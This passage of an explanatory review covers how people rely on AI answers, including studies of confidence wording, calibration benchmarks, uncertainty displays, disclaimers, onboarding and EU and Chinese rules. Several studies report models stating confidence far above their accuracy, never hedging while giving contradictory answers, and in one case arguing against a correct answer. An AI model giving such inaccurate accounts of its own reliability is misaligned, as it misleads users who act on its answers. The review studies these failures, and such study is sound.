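The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. In the table, "matched" means the wording follows the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
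| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers' confidence in the exam answers was off by 26 to 29 percentage points, mostly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. They could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with almost 1 for the models' own confidence.

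The way the researchers chose questions makes the overestimates hard to apply to everyday use. GPT-4o mini got 85 per cent right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63 per cent in the experiment, because the selection included many questions on which it had low confidence. Readers could not know this, so someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, since knowing a model's average accuracy doesn't help anyone rank its answers.

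Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model's explanations might fail to reflect its internal confidence, even when that confidence is useful. Training on human preferences may reward detailed, convincing explanations, or a model that has already given an answer may then produce the text that best fits that answer. Their experiments do not test either hypothesis.

### Longer explanations

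In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that differed in certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. The long explanations for GPT-3.5's answers had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and one of these phrases, in about nine words.

People's confidence rose with each step up in the certainty phrases, as one would hope, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. Long explanations produced more confidence than short ones (Bayes factor 25), and short ones more than the bare statement (Bayes factor above 100). The extra text did not help people find errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence favoured no difference by about four to one. A longer explanation therefore makes people readier to accept an answer (the criterion) but no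 better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

### Matching the words to the confidence

The researchers simulated matched wording after collecting the ratings, so no participant used an assistant whose wording followed its confidence. Participants saw each certainty phrase about equally often at every level of model confidence. The researchers then set two thresholds, for example 65 and 75 per cent for GPT-3.5, and kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit: "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one.

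In these ratings, the discrimination gap shrank by about 65 per cent for GPT-3.5, 35 per cent for PaLM 2 and 51 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap shrank by about 71 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 48 per cent for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model, which tended to be underconfident.

These are probably slight overestimates, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement did not depend on choosing a good threshold.

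The certainty phrases also changed the content of the explanations, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure. In one case, GPT-3.5 argued against its own correct answer and recommended a wrong one. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the model instead rewrote its original explanation in a more or less certain tone. Readers reached AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689 for the two exam models, so the benefit does not depend on asking the model to argue against itself.

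Steyvers and colleagues measured the model's confidence first and used it to select the wording. This requires prompting the model twice, but it also avoids relying on the model to choose its own hedges, which older models did badly. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) found that GPT and Gemini models never hedged when asked for a short answer, even when they gave contradictory answers to the same question on repeated attempts. When told to hedge if uncertain, the best model scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 means that the wording matches the model's consistency and a model that always sounds certain would score 0.5.

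### Is the confidence of newer models informative?

Wording matched to a model's confidence can be no more informative than that confidence. Because companies often don't release token probabilities, most of the evidence on 2025 and 2026 models concerns stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked. Stated confidence differs from the signal Steyvers and colleagues used, and its quality varies a great deal.

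*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options, with 25 per cent confidence each time, would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing would, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

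The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That contrast is weak, since its score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which one a model lacks. Flash-Lite's result is clearer and shows that a recently released model won't necessarily score well.

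Three other studies report average stated confidence next to accuracy:

- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from pictures of charts.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked them to name the author of a text.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predict whether it could settle open conjectures in geometric analysis, then let it try.

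| Task | Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Authorship | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Authorship | Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Authorship | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

On some tasks, the newest models are close to calibrated on average, and the Claude models tended to understate their confidence on both the authorship and chart tasks. On other tasks, the stated confidence is far off. The conjectures are a severe test because the model had picked problems it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and because forecasting future work is harder than judging a finished answer.

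The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. Their AUC was 0.714, although this figure is imprecise because only nine of the 87 problems were solved. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who used the forecasts only to decide which problems to try first would do better than by choosing at random, but would waste a lot of time by taking "75 per cent" literally.

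The authorship results show the same pattern. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 52 per cent of the time. The published shares imply that it was right on about 3 per cent of its other answers. A designer who had tested the model on this task could use these numbers to choose sensible wording, though "25 per cent" would have to become something like "about as likely as not".

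In other settings, a model's confidence is about the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so relabelling that confidence can't help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini's confidence had a similar distribution for correct and incorrect answers across a wide mix of tasks. Sánchez also reports that models searching a folder of financial documents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That result deserves less weight because it comes from a single-author company study with 41 questions and an automatic grader that affected some of the conclusions.

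### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Confident but wrong advice can leave people less accurate than no advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists 15 medical cases that people judged as cancer or benign. In one, 86 per cent of people were right on their own, but only 46 per cent were right with help from the AI, which was wrong with 94 per cent confidence. People's average accuracy rose from 52 to 77 per cent in the 12 cases where the AI was right and fell from 57 to 27 per cent in the three where it was wrong. Over all 15 cases, it rose from 53 to 67 per cent, below the AI's 80 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of the advice, which might have misled people even without a number attached.

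In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions of the screenshot included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was correct.

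On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence markings were meaningless, but they affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. People rated even the answers marked as low confidence above the middle of the scale.

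The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Overall, trust fell more for high-confidence answers than for low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that conservative labels may be safer. But people who had seen a high-confidence sign tended to begin with more trust, so their higher starting point may explain part of the larger fall.

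With practice, people may learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence reports. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged over many trials whether an AI was right, using only its reported confidence. They improved when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. However, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose also reads the answer itself, and may never find out whether it was correct.

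### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

Warren and colleagues compared several displays: a text label, a percentage (85 or 30 per cent), a prominent bubble, source icons, and sources combined with cautious or confident language. Before participants knew the correct answer, labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, but no display changed trust significantly compared with having none.

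Average trust is a poor way to choose between confidence displays, though. A good display should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, so its average effect could well be zero. A more relevant test is whether people reacted more strongly to the difference between high and low confidence in one format than in another. The researchers found no sign of this for perceived accuracy.

Part of the problem may be that users understand the word "confidence" differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that people interpreted a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If users read "85 per cent" that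 way, even perfectly calibrated numbers could make them check less.

A single score for a whole answer also hides differences between its parts, since a chatbot may be right about a disease and wrong about its treatment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people in four groups of 48. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and one saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

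| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| d′ (calculated from these shares) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting single words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less sure of their own answers.

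The diagram of reasoning steps also discouraged checking. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 56 per cent without any display to 32 per cent with the diagram, and web searches fell from 34 to 25 per cent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess reliability without outside sources. If so, they should have accepted fewer wrong answers with the diagram, but they accepted just as many. A simpler explanation is that a detailed display makes people think somebody has already checked the answer.

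The experiment doesn't show that finer detail is useless in principle, because each display used a different kind of score. The scores for the whole answer and for the steps were confidence ratings generated by the model, while the highlighting used word probabilities. A word can have a low probability merely because a synonym would have worked as well, and a model can assign a high probability to a false word. The researchers deliberately did not select scores for being informative, because they wanted to test the ones current methods produce.

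Showing users an AI's confidence has helped in some experiments. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations did not immediately change how much they relied on it. But the display also has to tell users more than they can work out for themselves. Tatasciore and colleagues' labels for uncrewed vehicles showed that an accurate scale alone is not enough.

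### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the model's wording to its confidence improved people's confidence ratings but not their own answers. After rating each exam answer, participants chose one of the four options themselves. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Participants could better judge which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to choose better ones.

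This problem disappears when there are only two options, such as the periscope task's two classes of ship. With four options, or an open question, a warning's value depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong. User B's maximum of 88 correct answers assumed that B's errors were independent of the AI's, so that B was right on 18 of the 30 questions the AI got wrong. If B were wrong on all 30, even a perfect confidence signal would leave the total at 70, the same as if B accepted every answer unread.

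People and models tend to fail on the same questions. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with the majority answers of small groups of people on tasks from science questions to detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9 per cent of questions and the groups on 49.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the groups would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 8.9 per cent, partly because some tasks were hard for both. The groups correctly answered only about 29 per cent of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 60 per cent of those it got right.

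Choosing between the people's answers and the model's could have gained at most those 8.9 points. Xu and colleagues gave a question to the people when the model seemed unsure, and gained 0.4 points. Part of the shortfall arose because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. But on the questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right only 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model. Handing all of those questions to people would have made the results worse, even though the model's doubt was justified.

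*Who Should I Trust* (2023) also found few cases that only the person or only the AI could handle, and its methods for calibrating trust improved team performance by just 3 to 4 per cent. Theoretical work is consistent with this. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) makes the correlation between the partners' errors a central term in its model. According to a theorem in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), successful delegation requires a rule calibrated well enough to identify when the person is the better predictor and when the model is. That comparison requires an estimate of the person's accuracy as well as the model's confidence.

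A warning can still help someone who can't correct the answer alone but can look it up, ask an expert or decline to act. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia part of their study not to look anything up, but a patient who reads "I am not sure" about a dose can call a pharmacist.

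## Warnings and descriptions of weaknesses given before use

When a model expresses doubt about an answer, that doubt is only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own errors. A system's maker can also tell users in advance about weaknesses found in testing. This can be a general warning ("this system can make mistakes"), an overall accuracy figure, or a description of the cases in which the system fails.

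### Knowing how much to doubt and what to doubt

Suppose an AI answers 30 questions. It gets 19 of 20 ordinary questions right, but only 2 of 5 questions of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another, so it is right 22 times in all. Three users each know one thing about the AI. When they reject its answer, they use their own answer, which is right 60 per cent of the time on every kind of question.

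| What the user knows | What the user does | Right answers accepted (of 22) | Wrong answers accepted (of 8) | d′ | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can make mistakes | Accepts half the answers at random | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| It is right 73 per cent of the time | Accepts 73 per cent at random | about 16 | about 6 | 0 | about 21 |
| It often fails on the two difficult kinds | Accepts only the ordinary answers | 19 | 1 | about 2.2 | 25 |

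The general warning and the accuracy figure apply equally to all 30 answers, so they can change how many answers a user accepts but give no reason to doubt one more than another. The figure does help the second user, who should accept every answer and get 22 right, because 73 per cent is better than 60.

The description helps the third user only if the user can recognise the difficult questions and does better on them than the AI. If the user were right on only 30 per cent of the difficult questions, like the AI, the total would fall from 25 to 22, the same as if the user accepted everything.

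### General warnings

A general warning could still help people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check, as Kim's randomly placed first-person hedges seem to have done. But those hedges kept appearing next to answers, while a disclaimer at the start is easy to forget. Kim's participants read a disclaimer at the start, and those who then saw no hedges still overrelied on the AI a great deal. No group used the AI without the disclaimer, though, so it may have helped somewhat.

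Repeating the disclaimer with every answer may not solve the problem. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people get used to a warning that appears regardless of the topic or risk, and start to ignore it. They may also take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign that the system is honest and aware of its limits. The warning could then raise their trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

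### Accuracy figures

People respond to accuracy figures, but not always sensibly. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 87 per cent of the time. Trust generally fell as the researchers lowered the accuracy they claimed for the AI. But even people who read that it was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between the two answers, trusted it more than people who saw no figure.

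The claim of 50 per cent had almost no effect when Lai and Tan also expressed it as a frequency. People may therefore react to a number without working out what it implies. The extra trust helped in this task, where people alone do hardly better than chance, but the same reaction to a poor system would have done harm.

The effect is also unreliable. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports a later experiment on fake reviews in which guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

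Once people start using a system, they can compare its stated accuracy with what they see. *Understanding the effect of accuracy on trust in machine learning models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied this. According to Cabrera, Perer and Hong in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the 2019 study found that observed accuracy significantly affected trust and reliance, though people agreed with the model only slightly less when its observed accuracy was lower. The accuracy a maker states may therefore matter less once users have some experience.

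Everyday users may also struggle to interpret the performance figures that AI companies publish. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the example of 85 per cent accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, and recommends simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. A summary organised by kind of task would be closer to a description of failure cases.

### Descriptions of failure cases

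Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions. They recruited 225 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly among three tasks, with three groups of 25 for each task. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the same answers with what the researchers call behaviour descriptions. The researchers later removed 16 people who failed an attention check or scored very poorly.

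Each person classified 30 items. The AI's answers were simulated, with the same pattern of errors as in the example above. They were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another. People in both AI groups read that the AI was 90 per cent accurate, although the true figure was 73 per cent. The descriptions gave the AI's accuracy for that kind of item or, where there were more than two possible answers, named the classes it confused, as in "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time".

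| Task | Difficult kinds | Overall accuracy: descriptions compared with no AI | Accuracy on difficult kinds: descriptions compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | Under 50 words; more than 3 exclamation marks | about 14 points higher | no significant difference |
| Satellite images, 10 classes | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | no significant difference | no significant difference |
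| Birds, 10 species | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | about 8 points higher | higher for woodpeckers only |

(The 14 and 8 points are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.)

The descriptions worked as intended in the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but those who saw only the AI's answer trusted it and did significantly worse. Adding the description removed this harm, because it warned people about the answer and they had the skill to correct it.

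People judged the satellite images correctly about 90 per cent of the time without help. They noticed the AI's errors whether or not anyone had described them, so the descriptions helped little.

Participants who were given descriptions of the AI's weaknesses did no better on the difficult hotel reviews than people without them. According to the description, the AI was right only 20 per cent of the time about reviews with four exclamation marks, which are easy to recognise. There were only two possible answers, so the opposite verdict would be right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on all ten difficult reviews would have got seven right without any skill at spotting fakes. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI. "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this, so choose the other answer" might have worked better than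 a percentage.

Developers can sometimes fix a failure instead of describing it to users. For the reviews, a program could count exclamation marks and reverse the verdict. Most failures are harder to fix. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that repairing one problem often caused others, and new training data can be expensive or hard to get. A description is therefore most useful when the developer can identify a failure but can't yet fix it, and the user can correct the resulting errors.

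The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that informing people of an AI's behaviour "can significantly improve AI-assisted decision making". Overall accuracy improved significantly only relative to having no AI. Comparing people who had descriptions with people who saw the AI's answers alone isolates the effect of the descriptions, and the first group did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

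Cabrera and colleagues also propose that descriptions make people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, because its errors now seem confined to known cases. That would be sensible, since answers without a description were 95 per cent reliable. In the reviews task, the midpoint of the estimated gain over working alone on ordinary items was about 20 points with descriptions and 14 without. The researchers do not report a significant difference between the two AI groups, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

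People with and without descriptions gave similar ratings for how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it and whether they would use it again, so interviewing users after the bird task would not have revealed the improvement on woodpeckers.

Participants also did not have to remember the descriptions, because each one appeared beside the item it concerned, much like a confidence label on a single answer. Someone who reads a list of weaknesses on the first day has to recall it weeks later and recognise that it applies. The students in the periscope experiment seem to have made only partial use of their advance warning.

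### Training before use

Onboarding, a short training session before people start using a system, can teach them about its weaknesses. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) used an algorithm to find kinds of cases where people should rely more on the AI or more on themselves, and described them in plain-language rules. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in images. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79 per cent of the time, but people using the AI without onboarding were right only 77.2 per cent of the time. Onboarding with the rules raised accuracy, while onboarding without them did not raise it significantly. This suggests that the rules helped and that practice at the task was not enough.

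On exam questions, the same kind of onboarding had no additional effect. The AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. People working with the AI answered about 75 per cent of questions correctly with or without onboarding, slightly more than the AI alone. One likely reason is that people could improve on few of the AI's answers, so rules about when to prefer their own judgement were of little use.

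General lessons about chatbots have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year secondary school pupils to read either a control text or a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong ones. The educational text did not significantly reduce this overreliance, but it made pupils ignore more of the correct advice. It apparently made them more suspicious without helping them tell which recommendations were wrong.

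Practice may work better than reading about a system's weaknesses. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models fail. Pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

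| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| d′ for accepting prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts and asked significantly more follow-up questions. Their opinions of the chatbot's answers also depended more, as they should, on whether the prompt was complete. Their final scores were modestly but significantly higher. The difference in d′, which measures how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones before seeing any answer, was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it.

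The study gives weaker evidence of cause than Puppart and Aru's, because the school timetable determined which classes got the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may also have differed in motivation or ability. The two studies also can't show that practice works better than reading, because the participants' ages, the tasks and the measures all differed. But the workshop taught pupils to look for a particular fault, missing information in a prompt, which the test also contained.

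The pupils' questionnaire answers again did not show which of them used the chatbot well, because neither their opinions of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted their final scores.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Newer chatbots are less likely than older ones to warn that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They also sent 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin to the models that could read images. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. A recommendation to see a doctor did not count.

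| Year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and disclaimer rates differed a good deal between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers. By 2025 none of the four models tested did so in more than 2.1 per cent, so the decline for written questions is clear.

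For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included a disclaimer with 26.9 per cent of mammograms, 68.8 per cent of X-rays and 26.0 per cent of skin images. Averaging the four models gives about 10.4 per cent, so the published number may have a misplaced decimal point. Disclaimers became rarer for images too, but probably only by about half.

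The tests ended in April 2025, and no later count of the same kind seems to exist. Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through their programming interfaces, so their data would not include any notice shown on a company's chat page.

The disappearance of disclaimers such as "I am an AI and not a doctor" deprives users of a general reminder, but not of a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the statement is equally true of both. Models did include disclaimers more often with images that showed signs of disease than with healthy ones, but a severe case is not necessarily one that a model is likely to get wrong. Among written questions, models included disclaimers in only 2.5 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions and 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies, compared with 12.6 per cent for mental health.

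More accurate models included fewer disclaimers with images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues worry that this will lead people to overestimate the models, since even an accurate one cannot replace a doctor. They recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the case is. The research on warning fatigue gives reason to doubt that every answer should carry a disclaimer. Adapting the wording to the case is more promising, particularly if it also reflected how often the model fails on that kind of question.

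### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties that resemble all three kinds of advance statement. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, and Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically. Article 50 is about telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

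| Duty | Who is meant to benefit | Closest kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: state the level of accuracy | Deployer | Accuracy figure |
| Article 13: state known circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people | Deployer | Description of failure cases |
| Article 14: enable awareness of automation bias | People overseeing the system | General warning |
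| Article 50: disclose that the user is dealing with an AI | User | None, as it only identifies the source |

The duty to state what affects accuracy comes closest to the descriptions that helped Cabrera's participants with woodpeckers. A provider might have to disclose that a diagnostic system does worse on blurred images. But this information goes to the hospital in the instructions for use, while Cabrera's participants saw each description beside the item it applied to. Article 14 should help some of the information reach the person using the system, because that person must be able to understand the system's limits. To use the evidence well, a provider would display each limit beside the cases it affects.

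The duty concerning automation bias has less support. Someone can know that people rely too much on machines and still not know which output is wrong. General reminders did not improve people's use of advice in the mission task of *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

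These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation set fixed delays for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Article 13* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The regulation also revised the duty to promote AI literacy. A&O Shearman call the revised duty an obligation of means, so companies must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. A text like Puppart and Aru's might satisfy such a duty without reducing overreliance.

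Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to tell people from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission says this will let people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". That is a lot to expect of a notice that is the same for every answer. The notice is better suited to other dangers the Commission mentions, such as fraud and impersonation, where users wrongly think that a person is speaking.

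China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with a different problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them in April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes them as standards and limits for "emotional interaction services", with liability for providers. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. An easy exit may help someone who has become too attached to an AI companion, but it doesn't help a user judge whether the companion's advice about a medicine is right.

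## Explanations that argue for an answer

In experiments, explanations have often made people accept more of an AI system's advice, including advice that was wrong. Many researchers had expected explanations to reduce overreliance, because a bad reason gives users grounds to reject a particular answer, while a list of weaknesses tells them only which kinds of answer to doubt.

### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

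The best-known evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which was published before chatbots were common. The paper responded to a flaw in earlier studies that had found explanations improved people's accuracy. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with its help, so explanations could have helped merely by making people accept more advice. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, for example, people with the AI were right 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI alone.

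Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In two, people judged whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from a study guide for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned after every item whether they had been right.

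Some people worked alone. Others saw a recommendation and a confidence percentage from an AI called Marvin, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the usual explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. No program at the time could write a reasonable argument about a logic question, so one of the researchers shortened the study guide's explanation of the right option to two sentences at most and made up an argument in the same style for every wrong option.

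| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in a pilot study | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Effect of an explanation where the AI was wrong, compared with confidence alone | Less accurate | 5% more accurate | Less accurate |
| People who said they mostly ignored the AI | 23% | 30% | 11% |

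People who saw only the recommendation and the confidence percentage judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the AI and 82 per cent for people working alone in the main study. People who also saw highlighted words judged 88 per cent correctly. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence percentage in any of the three tasks.

Except with book reviews, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in the overall figures. In the review tasks, the AI was right on 42 items and wrong on 8, so a gain of 2 percentage points when it was right offsets a loss of about 10 points when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues report no significance tests for this split, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

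Book reviews may have been an exception because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed these mistakes early and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant stopped following the AI after it gave two wrong answers.

The confidence percentage was already a good guide to when the AI was right. In each review task, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident, and about 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted every recommendation in the confident half and judged the rest with the 82 per cent accuracy of unaided people would get about 44.5 of the 50 beer reviews right. That is 89 per cent, the same as the group that saw only the confidence percentage. The experiment shows that explanations added nothing to an informative confidence figure. It can't show how explanations compare with a recommendation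 alone, because no group saw one.

### A reason for every answer

This kind of explanation presents evidence for whatever the AI recommends. For example, an AI called Marvin wrongly judged a book review to be positive, with 62.7 per cent confidence. An explanation correctly highlights the review's most positive sentence, but a reader who stops there misses the negative ending.

Since every recommendation comes with an argument, the presence of an argument is not a diagnostic cue. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a cue deserves:

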